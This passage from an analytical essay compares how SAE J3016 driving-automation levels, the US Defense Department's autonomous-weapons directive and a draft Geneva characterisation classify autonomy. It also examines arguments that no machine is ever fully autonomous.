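An average takeover time is a poor guide to how much warning a car should give. Suppose that 95 out of 100 drivers take over three seconds after a request, and the other five take fifteen seconds. The average is 3.6 seconds, but if the feature switches off after ten seconds, five of the cars will have nobody driving them for the next five seconds. At 120 km/h, each will travel about 167 metres in that time. Drivers who never respond have no takeover time, so they may be missing from the average. A designer needs to know how long the slowest drivers take and how many do not respond.

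A driver can also take the wheel without understanding the situation. Inagaki cites Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected at high altitude after the airspeed readings disagreed, and the pilots then handled the aircraft so badly that they lost control of it. They had taken over, so measuring how quickly they responded would not have revealed the problem. They also had far more training than most drivers, although recovering a stalled airliner is harder than taking control of a car in a traffic jam.

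Cameras that watch the driver are only a partial solution. At Level 2, a camera can check whether her eyes are on the road, but not whether she is paying attention. At Level 3 she is allowed to look elsewhere, so where she looks reveals less about whether she could take over. Inagaki also asked what the car should do if the camera shows that she is in no state to drive. It could ask her to take over, though she would probably miss the request, or it could handle the situation itself. If it can always handle the situation itself, it doesn't need her as a fallback.

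### What the public understands

*A Taxonomic Odyssey*, by Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), reviews the criticism of J3016 and reports on a workshop with seven experts. It cites a 2021 study that found 92% of European consumers thought they could already buy a self-driving car, from many different brands. No Level 3 car had gone on sale in Europe at that time.

The finding shows that people misunderstood what was on the market, but not that the levels caused the misunderstanding. Many of them may never have heard of the levels. Brand names are another possible cause, since the same study found that drivers felt less responsible for driving safely when a system's name contained "auto" or "automatic" instead of "assist".

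Kim and colleagues report research by Seppelt and colleagues, who concluded that only the two ends of the scale were clear to consumers. Seppelt's team tried other names for the levels and found that people understood "assistive driving" better than "driver assistance", but they found no best wording for Levels 2, 3 and 4. This is a problem because the difference between Levels 2 and 3 determines whether a driver may look away from the road. Some new Level 2 systems make that difference harder to see by letting drivers take their hands off the wheel and by changing lanes without the driver prompting them.

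It is fair to judge the J3016 levels by how well the public understands them, because SAE International lists usefulness in "engineering, law, media, and public discourse" among its guiding principles. One defence of J3016 is that it is a technical document. Kim and colleagues say that SAE International wrote it for experts and that its language does not suit anyone else.

Experts also get the levels wrong. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that inconsistent descriptions can prevent even researchers from working out which level a study was about. They themselves class lane keeping assistance as Level 1, but SAE International excludes it from the levels because it intervenes only for a moment, and reserves Level 1 for features that steer continuously, such as lane centring. The two features sound alike, and a driver could easily confuse them too.

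Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute now uses three categories to explain automated driving to the public. In assisted driving, the driver keeps full responsibility. In automated driving, the car has responsibility until it prompts the driver to take over. In autonomous driving, the car needs no driver. These categories are easier to remember than six levels and put the driver's role first, which is what most car owners need. A driver in the second category still has to respond to the prompt, so the scheme explains the problem with Level 3 but doesn't solve it. Kim and colleagues found that proposing a clearly better classification than J3016 was "far from straightforward".

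### Do the levels form a ladder?

Kim and colleagues also describe a 2020 objection by the social researchers Erik Stayton and Jack Stilgoe, who argued that J3016 implies that automation increases in a straight line, directly replaces human work, and is better when there is more of it. They also thought that the levels neglected cooperation between people and machines, and the roads and other infrastructure on which automated cars depend.

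SAE International describes the levels as "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that they are names rather than ranks. They do not imply that Level 4 is better than Level 2, uses more sophisticated technology, or will arrive later. SAE International gives the example of airport shuttles on enclosed tracks, which have been at Level 4 for decades and have a much easier job than a Level 3 car on open roads in bad weather.

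Calling the levels "nominal" goes too far. Blood groups are nominal because they have no natural order, but each SAE level from 2 to 4 includes everything the machine does at the level below and adds something. Level 5 then removes the limits on where the machine can do it. The 2021 edition describes a "step-wise progression through the levels". The numbers rank how much of the driving the machine does, even if they do not rank machines by quality or difficulty. People who see a scale from 0 to 5 may understandably think that 5 is the aim. Inagaki suggested that SAE International should have called them modes, and the section headings in the 2021 edition now offer "category" as an alternative to "level".

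The airport shuttle also shows why Stayton and Stilgoe wanted more attention to a car's surroundings. SAE International accepts that what a feature does and where it can do it are separate, and that the scale combines them for simplicity. It proposes stating the level together with the operational design domain. That would distinguish the shuttle from a city taxi, but only if companies and journalists give both, even though "Level 4" alone is much easier to fit in a headline.

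SAE International has a weaker answer to criticism about cooperation. In some experimental cars, the driver and the software turn the steering wheel together, and each can sense the force the other applies. Kim and colleagues say that J3016 does not deal adequately with this kind of shared control. SAE International forbids fractional levels such as 2.5 because they would blur the strict division of roles between the user and the system. That division helps establish who was supposed to be doing what before a crash, but it poorly describes a car that the driver and the software steer together.

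### Whether driver assistance leads to driverless cars

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, rejects the idea that a company can move up the levels by improving one product. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026), it calls the attempt to turn driver assistance into full autonomy a "false summit". It argues that only a purpose-built system can safely reach maturity at Level 4, and only after experience on the road with no human in the car. A person who supervises a car may help it through unusual situations without realising it, so the developers never find out how the car would have coped.

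The argument fits J3016. A Level 2 feature can be a good product even if it occasionally misses a hazard, because the driver is there to catch the mistake. A Level 4 feature has to catch its own mistakes and bring the car to a safe stop when it can't continue. A company could spend years making a Level 2 feature smoother and more comfortable without developing these abilities.

Waymo has a commercial interest in making this argument. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) notes that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with a long head start, and that rapid advances in AI could still open a faster route. The argument's obvious target is Tesla, which sells a driver assistance system called Full Self-Driving and hopes to make it driverless. Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* describes Tesla's approach as learning from millions of cars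 whose drivers catch the errors. This is a reasonable reply to part of Waymo's argument, because a driver who takes over marks a situation that Tesla's engineers should examine, even if she may prevent them from seeing what the car would have done.

Waymo's 200 million miles are strong evidence that a purpose-built system can work, but much weaker evidence that no other approach can. According to Electrek, Tesla had driven about 380,000 miles without supervision a year after starting its taxi service, so a company that began with driver assistance has already reached driverless operation on a small scale. Waymo claims that this route cannot produce a safe driverless system, and 380,000 miles are far too few to test that claim with a useful comparison of serious crash rates.

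## How weapons are sorted by autonomy

The US military sorts its weapons into classes by who chooses the target after someone has switched the weapon on, not by numbered levels like those SAE International uses for driving. The test comes from the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a directive that governs how the American armed forces develop, buy and use such weapons. Diplomats in Geneva have drafted a similar test for a possible international agreement. Under either test, a weapon's classification can depend on how its operator uses it.

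### Who chooses the target

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". A semi-autonomous system is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous system is a kind of autonomous system that selects and engages targets by itself but lets its operators end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.

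A gunner who picks out one tank and fires a homing missile at it is using a semi-autonomous weapon. A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles by itself, while a sailor stands ready to switch it off, is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. A drone that finds and attacks targets in an area, with nobody able to call it back, is an unsupervised autonomous weapon.

Here, an operator has selected a target only if she has identified a particular target or a discrete group, such as one formation of tanks or one flight of aircraft. The directive states that a type of target, such as a model of tank, is not a specific group. A commander who orders a strike on the column of tanks now crossing a bridge has therefore selected the targets, but if she sends a weapon to attack any tank of a given model, the weapon selects them.

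A weapon remains semi-autonomous as long as an operator decides what it attacks, even if software does nearly everything else. The software can find possible targets, track and identify them, point them out to the operator, rank the ones she has selected, choose when to fire and guide the missile to the target.

Under the directive, two operators can both count as selecting targets even if one studies the video for ten minutes and the other clicks on whatever the software highlights. The directive also requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which might rule out the second operator's way of working. But Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that this standard has no formal definition. American diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of judgment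 depends on the circumstances.

The definitions also differ in that a weapon is autonomous if it *can* select its own targets, but semi-autonomous if its designers *intend* it to engage only targets that an operator has selected. A missile could fit both descriptions if its software can select targets on its own but its crews have orders never to use that mode. For the purpose of approval, the directive counts a weapon with both modes as autonomous. Officials can check this capability because engineers can test whether a missile attacks a target that no one assigned to it, whereas nobody can find a car's SAE level by testing it.

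The classification of missiles that lock on to a target after launch also depends partly on the crew's intention and timing. Such a missile flies to an area, turns on its seeker and homes in on what the seeker finds. The Pentagon calls it semi-autonomous if the crew uses tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker will detect only the targets they selected. If a crew fired the same missile at an empty stretch of road in the hope that a tank would come along, the missile would be selecting the target.

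These missiles also show why the three classes do not quite match the idea of a person in, on or out of the loop. A gunner who approves a target is in the loop when she fires. A few seconds later she may be unable to stop the missile, but it is still classed as a semi-autonomous weapon.

### A revision that has yet to appear

The Pentagon issued the original directive in November 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the original, describes the new edition as the first major policy update since 2012 in his commentary *NOTEWORTHY* (Scharre, 2023). Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). He said its purpose was partly to clarify the language, and that it did not prohibit any particular weapon.

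Human Rights Watch (2023) welcomed some additional design and review requirements but thought some changes to definitions were harmful and key terms were still ambiguous. The 2012 definition, as quoted at the time by the Federation of American Scientists, referred to intervention by "a human operator". The 2023 definition has only "an operator", but the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person, so an AI program cannot be the operator who selects a semi-autonomous weapon's targets. This avoids a gap in the scales for AI agents and satellites.

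On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered another revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, who heads the Pentagon, 90 days to issue the revision and required a review every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new edition, so the 2023 definitions are still the ones to use. We can only guess how the revision would change them.

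Trump's memorandum gives no instructions about the definitions. It calls for an update that accounts for rapid changes in AI and ensures that AI systems respect the chain of command. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. If the Pentagon used that idea to define the classes, a weapon's class might depend more on whether someone can correct it and less on who chose the target. The distinction could soon matter more, since NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the military's April 2026 targeting doctrine envisages AI that initiates actions while people monitor it.

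Yearly reviews would let the Pentagon correct bad definitions quickly. They would also make the classes less dependable for developers, who need to know early in a project whether their weapon will require senior officials' approval. A munition that was semi-autonomous when development began could be classed as autonomous two revisions later.

### The draft definition in Geneva

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on lethal autonomous weapons notes that international forums have not agreed on a definition of them. The Group of Governmental Experts working on the subject has provisionally agreed on what it calls a characterisation.

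The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of 18 December, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of one or more weapons and technological components. The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in the execution of those tasks.

The experts added that a weapon can still be in the class if a human operator has set its target parameters. Somebody always sets some parameters, even if only by loading software that recognises tanks. If this counted as intervention, a government could claim that every weapon it owned was under human control, and the class would be empty. Under the draft, classification depends on whether a person takes part while the machine is identifying, selecting and engaging targets, not on whether a person gave it instructions beforehand.

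The parameters are still important because the draft also lists measures that states should take with weapons in the class, including limits on the types of target, the length of the operation, the area and the number of attacks. A commander who sends a weapon to a smaller area for a shorter time therefore does more to comply with the proposed rules, but they still apply to the weapon.

"Lethal" is slightly misleading in this definition, since the experts specify that a weapon can be in the class even when someone uses it only to damage equipment. They also don't distinguish supervised from unsupervised weapons, so a gun that fires by itself is in the class even if a sailor is watching it, as long as it can work without her. American policy, however, exempts some supervised weapons, such as those that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles, from the senior review for autonomous weapons.

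The group does not consider any part of its draft to have reached consensus until the whole text has. The draft allows for later changes to the characterisation and for the exclusion of certain types of system, so a weapon that fits the December 2025 wording might not fit a final agreement.

In November 2026, the convention's Seventh Review Conference gave the experts a two-year mandate to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Anews reported that countries failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, although the UN Secretary-General had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross called this a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states in a General Assembly committee had backed negotiations the month before. The dispute over legal force could also affect the definition, since a government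 may accept a broader one in a voluntary code than in a treaty that could prohibit some of its weapons.

### One munition, four cases

A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead. It circles over an area until it has a target, then dives into it and explodes. Suppose an army buys one with a camera, a radio link to its operator and software that can recognise a particular model of tank. The table shows how its autonomy class depends on what the operator does and what happens to the link.

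| Use | Who selects the target | Class under the US directive | Under the December 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator picks out one tank on the video and orders an attack | The operator | Semi-autonomous | Outside the class |
| The operator draws a box on a map and sets the model of tank, and the munition attacks the first one it finds | The munition | Autonomous, and operator-supervised if she can stop the attack in time | Inside the class |
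| The link fails after the operator has picked out a tank, and the munition finishes the attack | The operator | Semi-autonomous | Outside the class |
| The link fails while the munition is searching the box, and it goes on to attack a tank | The munition | Autonomous, with no supervision in practice | Inside the class |

The munition might destroy the same tank in all four cases. An operator who picks out the tank on the video can consider whether a farmhouse is too close, but if she only draws a box, she may not know that the tank exists. Both definitions put the boundary between these two cases, which is sensible because that is where a person stops judging a particular attack and starts judging a plan for attacks.

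The table classifies uses, but an official approving weapons has to classify the product. Under the directive, a munition with both modes needs approval as an autonomous weapon, even if its operators nearly always choose the tanks themselves. The Geneva draft also refers to what a system "can" do, so it would probably lead to the same result. A manufacturer that wants to sell the munition as semi-autonomous has to remove the box mode. That might take one software change, and another could restore it.

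The boundary is less clear if the operator draws a very small box. She might see one tank in a field, draw a box 50 metres wide around it and let the munition find it there. She has in effect selected that tank, much as she would with a missile that locks on after launch when only the intended target is in view. If she makes the box ten kilometres wide, she has selected only a type of target and a place. The class changes from semi-autonomous to autonomous somewhere between these sizes, but neither definition gives a width.

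Weapons that are clearly autonomous can also carry very different risks. Suppose that each hour, in every 100 square kilometres, one vehicle passes that the software would mistake for the right tank. A munition that watches one square kilometre for ten minutes will come across such a vehicle about once in 600 flights. A munition that watches 100 square kilometres for two hours will come across two per flight on average, and could attack the first before it finds a tank. Both munitions are in the same class, so the class alone doesn't tell a commander which risk she is taking. The Geneva draft deals with this by limiting area and duration.

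Losing the link is a common problem. In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research organisation in Washington, describe the continuous radio link as the shared weakness of today's unmanned systems. Electronic jamming, hills, distance or the curve of the Earth can cut it, and most drones then fall or drift off course. They also report that a single strike with a small piloted drone in Ukraine typically takes three to six people. An army that wants to use fewer people and keep attacking through jamming therefore has two reasons to stop having operators pick out each tank and instead have them mark an area where the weapon finds its own targets.

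The directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure, but it has no separate class for a weapon that has lost its link. The weapon's class depends on what it is programmed to do next. If it finishes an attack that the operator has already ordered, it can still be semi-autonomous. If it ends its search and crashes in an empty field, it selects no target. If it starts or continues a search of its own, it is autonomous.

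An operator-supervised weapon is supposed to let operators end an attack even when the weapon fails. If the stop command travels by radio and the munition keeps hunting when it loses the signal, an enemy can remove that supervision by jamming the radio. A designer should not call such a munition operator-supervised, even if the stop button works well in tests without jamming. A munition that breaks off its attack when it loses contact fits the class much better, but an army will be reluctant to buy one that the enemy can defeat so easily. The Geneva draft would have states ensure timely deactivation, build in a self-destruct or self-disabling mechanism, or do both.

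### Three separate dimensions

Scharre and Horowitz propose separating three things that people mix together when they call a weapon more autonomous: the human's role, the machine's complexity and the function the machine performs. A weapon can rank high in one and low in another.

If the operator of a loitering munition draws a box around an area instead of picking out individual tanks, her role shrinks and the munition takes over selecting targets. The munition is no more complex, because the same software recognises tanks in both modes. Installing a better route planner would make it more complex without changing the operator's role or the choice of targets. Both changes could be described as making the munition "more autonomous", but only the first should worry someone who cares about who decides to attack.

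Some very simple machines rank high on the other two dimensions. A mine that explodes when someone steps on it has almost no complexity, but it goes off without an operator. A surveillance drone that can cross a continent without help is far more complex but cannot attack anything. The directive applies to neither, since it excludes mines and unarmed craft.

Of the three dimensions, the directive's classes use the function and the human's role in it, but not the machine's complexity. A munition that dives on any radar signal of a certain frequency is in the same class as one whose software has learned from thousands of pictures to tell a tank from a bus. This makes the classes easier to apply, because nobody has to measure complexity. But the radar-seeking munition's behavior is easier to predict, which would matter to a legal reviewer. The Geneva draft would prohibit the use of weapons whose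 effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, so complexity could still determine whether a weapon is legal.

A paper from the National Defense University suggests instead that anyone who calls an AI system autonomous or semi-autonomous should specify which of its functions are autonomous, within what limits, and how those limits will work in practice. For the loitering munition, the description might be, "It navigates by itself. It selects tanks of one model within four square kilometres, for up to twenty minutes, and breaks off if it loses contact." This is short enough for an approval form, and it includes the size of the search area and the response to lost contact, which the three dimensions leave out.

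### Whether to replace the categories

A fuller description does not tell an official whether a weapon needs special approval, so someone still has to set a threshold. Legislators have also started to write proposals that rely on the existing one. A text from the U.S. Congress would require the Secretary of Defense to report any waiver under the directive, or a successor to it, within 30 days. Adam Schiff's Senate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, would set design and safety requirements for "autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems". If the Pentagon replaced its classes with an unrelated system, lawmakers would have to work out which weapons their rules covered.

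Tan argued in July 2026 that the Pentagon should update its definitions without overhauling them. He thinks democratic oversight needs a shared vocabulary, and he cites the Pentagon's falling-out with the AI company Anthropic as a sign that the public will increasingly take part in these debates. The terms are currently used inconsistently. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, but later in the same paper they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Tan himself thinks a natural reading of the directive is that the US military does not currently authorise any offensive fully autonomous weapons, but the directive only requires senior review of such weapons and does not identify which ones have passed.

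His main proposal concerns the "specific target group". The directive expressly excludes general classes and types, so it rules out a target as broad as "any armored vehicle" more clearly than he suggests. He says only that its repeated use of the word "particular" might do so. He also describes a case in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not settle whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one and still count as semi-autonomous.

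The delay matters because a tank travelling at 30 km/h can go ten kilometres in twenty minutes, so the tanks could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. After two minutes, the circle would cover only about three. If the reconnaissance aircraft has followed each tank to its hiding place, the swarm is still attacking the tanks that the commander selected. If the swarm instead attacks every similar tank within the 314 square kilometres, it is in effect searching a very large area for a type of target, and some of the tanks may belong to another unit. The Pentagon could address this by adding a rule on when a selection expires, which is the kind of update Tan has in mind.

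Bondar and Mande propose a larger change: extending the definition of an autonomous weapon to any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is part of a munition or runs on a computer elsewhere. They argue that officials still think of an autonomous weapon as the drone or munition that does the damage, while the decision about what to attack is moving into the software that commands it.

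A real weakness of the directive is that a weapon's classification can depend on where the "weapon system" ends, and the directive refers readers to a separate military dictionary for the meaning of that term. Suppose that software in a command post picks out a tank and sends its position to a munition, which flies there and destroys it. Considered alone, the munition is neither autonomous, because it did not select the tank, nor semi-autonomous, because no operator did. The munition and the software together are clearly autonomous.

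Bondar and Mande's definition would solve this, but they say it would also cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill. That could include a program that schedules fuel deliveries for a drone unit, so officials would have to review much software that never chooses a target. The Pentagon could instead state that a weapon system includes any software that selects its targets. The Geneva experts' "combination" of weapons and technological components can already include a munition and a distant computer if they are functionally integrated.

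## The claim that no system is fully autonomous

In July 2012, four months before the Pentagon issued its first directive on autonomous weapons, its advisory Defense Science Board denied that any machine is fully autonomous. The board wrote in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that "all autonomous systems are supervised by human operators at some level". On this view, even a munition that nobody can call back has a human supervisor, though whether that is true depends on what counts as supervision.

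### Why the Board wanted more autonomy but no levels

The Pentagon had asked the Board to look for new ways to use autonomy. The Board found that the armed forces were neglecting proven abilities, such as automatic landing and automatic return to base after a loss of radio contact. It blamed poor design, rushed deployment, operators' lack of trust in their machines, and the word "autonomy" itself, which made some journalists and military leaders imagine computers taking uncontrolled action. The Board brought up human supervision to answer that fear. Its sentence is part of an argument for using more autonomy, though it can sound like a call for caution.

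According to the Board, operators limit these machines by overseeing them, even if only at a high level, and designers do so by writing limits into the software. On software limits, the Board cited Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer known for the idea of bounded rationality. A program is limited by its information, its algorithms and the time it has to compute. The Board concluded that designers determine how independent an unmanned vehicle can be.

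It rejected levels of autonomy because they describe only the computer, while success depends on how well the computer and its operator work together. Levels also suggest that a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission, but a drone can be at different levels for different functions at the same time, and this combination changes when it comes in to land.

The Board thought the armed services had misread Sheridan's scale. He had offered it as a way to describe how a person and a computer share work at a given moment, but the services treated its levels as milestones in a development plan. Engineers then concentrated on the machine's functions and neglected the displays that would let an operator check what it was doing. The resulting designs coped with expected conditions but not with surprises, and the services had to add staff to cover the gaps. The Board wanted the Pentagon to decide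 instead which tasks people should do and which computers should do at each stage of a mission.

This is sensible advice, though it comes from the members' review of military studies and programmes, not from a comparison of projects run with and without levels. It also does not depend on the claim about supervision, because a development plan based on levels could produce a bad drone whether or not every drone has a supervisor.

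### Other arguments against full autonomy

Bradshaw and colleagues wrote their paper on the "seven deadly myths" in response to the Board's report. The beliefs they reject are that:

1. autonomy is a single quantity;
2. levels of autonomy are a sound scientific basis for development plans;
3. autonomy is a component that engineers can add to a machine;
4. "autonomous systems" are autonomous;
5. full autonomy would remove the need for people and machines to collaborate;
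6. machines simply replace or multiply human abilities, without changing the work;
7. full autonomy is possible and always desirable.

Bradshaw and colleagues argue against the fourth belief on the grounds that no machine or person can perform competently in every task and situation. A thermostat runs a home's heating without help, but it would fail outdoors in an Antarctic winter. A Navy SEAL seems highly autonomous, yet he depends on his team, and the team depends on the rest of the Navy. The researchers still consider full autonomy "barely possible" and accept that a factory may have good reasons to minimise human involvement in some jobs.

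David Mindell, a historian and engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who has built equipment for undersea robots, argues from history that no machine is fully autonomous. "Only a rock is truly autonomous," he writes in *Human, Remote, Autonomous* (2015), the opening chapter of his book *Our Robots, Ourselves*. He considers a machine that operates without any human direction useless, and he expects to find a "wrapper of human control" around any robot, however independent it looks.

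One of his examples is the search for the wreck of Air France Flight 447. Three autonomous submersibles took turns scanning the seabed, with no cable to the ship. When one surfaced, engineers downloaded its sonar data, charged its batteries and gave it a new search plan. After five days of rock and smooth sea floor, the engineers noticed a patch of fragments and sent the submersibles back to photograph it. The submersibles worked alone for hours, but they could not have found the aircraft without the people on the ship.

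Uncrewed aircraft can need even more people. In *War Robots Don't Have Minds of Their Own*, another excerpt from the book, Mindell counts more than 150 people behind each round-the-clock patrol by four Predator drones. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*, quotes the Board's figure of nineteen analysts for each 24-hour drone operation. The Board expected new wide-area sensors to raise that to as many as 2,000.

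Mindell told MIT News, in *Robots and us*, that he was arguing from 40 years of examples rather than first principles. Early plans for the Apollo programme treated the astronauts as passengers, but they ended up handling the moon landings. Engineers expected fully automated submersibles to be a step forward, but found that they worked better with even a little communication with people. Mindell told IEEE Spectrum that his book has 30 to 40 examples, and that human judgment tempered the machine's autonomy in every one.

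These examples are good evidence about expensive equipment and dangerous work, where owners have strong reasons to keep people involved, but weaker evidence about a cheap mine or munition, whose owner may not want it back. Mindell also used them to predict in 2015 that fully driverless cars would not be the most successful kind. He expected such cars only in niches such as college campuses and Disney World, but Waymo's driverless taxis now work on ordinary city streets. His claim that advanced vehicles still have a driver or pilot "somewhere in the network" is better supported, since robotaxi companies employ remote staff to help their cars.

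In *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen (2024) cites Elon Musk's failed 2015 prediction that cars would be completely autonomous by 2017, and argues that the "killer robots" people fear may likewise never materialise. But driverless taxis did arrive, several years late, so the comparison with cars now supports his argument less than when he wrote.

SAE International objects more narrowly to the word "autonomous", which J3016 avoids. Some people use the word only for Level 5 and others for every level, while some American states have defined it to cover roughly Level 3 and above. The word also doesn't show whether a car depends on outside help. SAE International would call a car cooperative if it needs data from other vehicles to do its job. In law, autonomy means self-government, but even the most advanced driving system follows its algorithms and its users' commands.

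SAE International nevertheless accepts in J3016 that a driving system may be autonomous if it performs all its functions "independently and self-sufficiently". J3016 therefore doesn't support the claim that nothing is autonomous, only the complaint that "autonomous" is a confusing word.

### The argument in steps

The Board did not set out its claim formally, but it needs something like this:

1. People design every machine and set limits on what it can do.
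2. People decide to use the machine, and choose where, when and for what.
3. Anyone who does either of these things supervises the machine at some level.
4. A machine is fully autonomous only if nobody supervises it at any level.
5. Therefore, no machine is fully autonomous.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and it is hard to think of a machine in service that people did not design and decide to use. But it is doubtful that designing or deploying a machine counts as supervising it. A supervisor watches the machine and steps in when needed, and a programmer does not do this after retiring.

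Bradshaw and colleagues argue that a fully autonomous machine would have to be competent at everything, and that no machine is. This is true, but it doesn't settle whether anyone is supervising a particular machine. A thermostat in an empty house, for example, is incompetent at nearly everything, yet it runs unsupervised.

### Four kinds of human involvement

Mindell suggests asking where the people are, who they are, what they are doing and when. The last question is especially useful here because people can be involved with a machine at four times. During design, they decide how it will respond to events. During mission planning, they choose the place, time and limits of a particular use. During live supervision, they watch the machine and can change what it does. Afterwards, they review what happened and decide what to change.

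The table applies this to a sea mine that explodes on contact, a ship's missile-defence system in automatic mode, and a drone that has lost its radio link and is flying home.

| Machine | Design | Mission planning | Live supervision | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea mine, months after a navy laid it | Engineers chose what sets it off | Officers chose where and when to lay it | None | Investigators can study the wreck |
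| Missile defence in automatic mode | Programmers defined what counts as a threat | The captain decided when to turn on automatic mode | An officer can switch it off, but perhaps not before the first shot | The crew can study the radar recordings |
| Drone without a link | Programmers told it to fly home | A planner chose its route and landing place | None until the link returns | The unit can read the flight log if the drone comes back |

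Suppose a navy mines a strait during a war, and a fishing boat hits one of the mines a month after the ceasefire. The engineers who designed the mine and the officers who laid it might all wish it had not exploded, but none of them could have stopped it. The 1907 Hague Convention on submarine mines requires a drifting contact mine to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it "ceases to control" it. By the treaty's standard, a person can design a mine, choose where to put it and then lose control of it.

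The missile-defence system does have a supervisor, but she may be too slow. Suppose the radar detects an object 12 km away, approaching at 400 metres a second, so that it will arrive in 30 seconds. The system fires after six seconds, but the officer on watch needs fifteen to work out whether the object is a friendly aircraft. She cannot prevent that shot, though she can switch the system off before it fires at anything else. She supervises the system's use of automatic mode, but not each decision to fire. The Board itself linked more autonomous platforms to friendly-fire deaths, and cited a study of the Patriot air-defence system in the second Gulf War.

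The drone's behaviour is the least alarming of the three. If it loses its link 100 km from base and flies home at 150 km/h, it spends 40 minutes without live supervision. The Board wanted the armed forces to use this function more, and rightly, because a drone that flies home is usually safer than one that drifts or crashes. But during those 40 minutes, nobody can redirect the drone if another aircraft blocks its runway.

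People supervise all three machines only if design or planning counts as supervision. If supervision has to be live, nobody supervises the mine or the drone, and the officer only partly supervises the missile-defence system. A review after an attack can't stop it, though it can improve the next design or lead to a prosecution.

### Is the claim trivial?

If designing a system counts as supervising it, people supervise every artefact, including mousetraps and arrows in flight. The claim that no system is fully autonomous is then true by definition, and it would not help an admiral choose between a mine and a torpedo that she can steer by wire.

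Some defences of autonomous weapons come close to this claim. *Autonomous control is human control* (2018), a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog, argues that a weapon's software embodies decision processes that people defined, because people wrote it. By that standard, a government could promise to keep every weapon under human control without changing any of them. Human Rights Watch warns about "fully autonomous weapons". If the Board is right that there are none, a government could also sign a ban on them and keep its whole arsenal.

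Agreement that people should stay in control settles little about what that control requires. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, describe human control as a watchword that gained ground "across the opinion spectrum". The European Society of International Law's *Filling the Empty Box* proposes to give the phrase some content by naming the functions that people must control and the criteria for judging whether they do.

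One reply is that the claim corrects a real mistake, because some people picture a fully autonomous machine as one with purposes of its own. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for AI that can develop its own objectives and lacks responsible human oversight. A sea mine has no objectives, so it is not fully autonomous in that sense. Reminding a frightened public of this is useful, but it doesn't tell a ship's captain whether anyone can turn the mine off.

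A better reply is that design decisions are human decisions, and often important ones. On Flight 447, the computers could have kept flying the plane without airspeed readings, but their programmers had designed them to hand control to the pilots. That decision was part of the cause of the crash. A 2015 working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, treats proper design, testing and training as ways to keep weapons controllable. These are good reasons to hold designers responsible for their choices, but not to call them supervisors, because a person can be responsible for a machine she can no longer stop.

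Machine learning also makes it harder to treat software as a list of its designers' decisions. In *Autonomy*, the philosopher Wheeler describes an experiment with a network that had learned to recognise pictures of cars. Researchers changed a few pixels, too slightly for a person to notice, and the network no longer classed the pictures as cars. Its designers had chosen its structure and training, but not that response, which they would not have predicted. Mindell answers that even unpredictable software acts within limits its creators imposed. That is true, but wide limits can allow many behaviours that the creators did not choose. For example, a chess program can make only legal moves but can still surprise and beat its programmer.

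### False reassurance

The Board's sentence can also mislead readers who take it in its ordinary sense. The Federation of American Scientists, summarising the report for the public, joked that the Board was not calling for Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, and then quoted the line about human operators. A reader could easily imagine someone at a screen with a stop button, which is roughly right for a Predator drone with a working link but wrong for a sea mine.

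Even when a person is monitoring the system, they may not be able to intervene effectively. According to *Human-controllable AI* (2025), highly autonomous systems typically act faster than people can react, and people who monitor a reliable system for a long time become less sensitive to signs of trouble. A second post on the Red Cross blog (2018) expresses doubt that people can meaningfully control autonomous weapons, partly because of these mental limits and the short time the machines have to act.

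The Board qualified its claim with "at some level" and never promised that a person watches every action. It also wanted better displays and training so that operators could supervise properly. But its report describes operators who did not trust their machines and machines that failed in new ways. An officer who wants to reassure the public should say who can stop the machine, how quickly, and what happens if the radio fails.

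### Autonomous at one task

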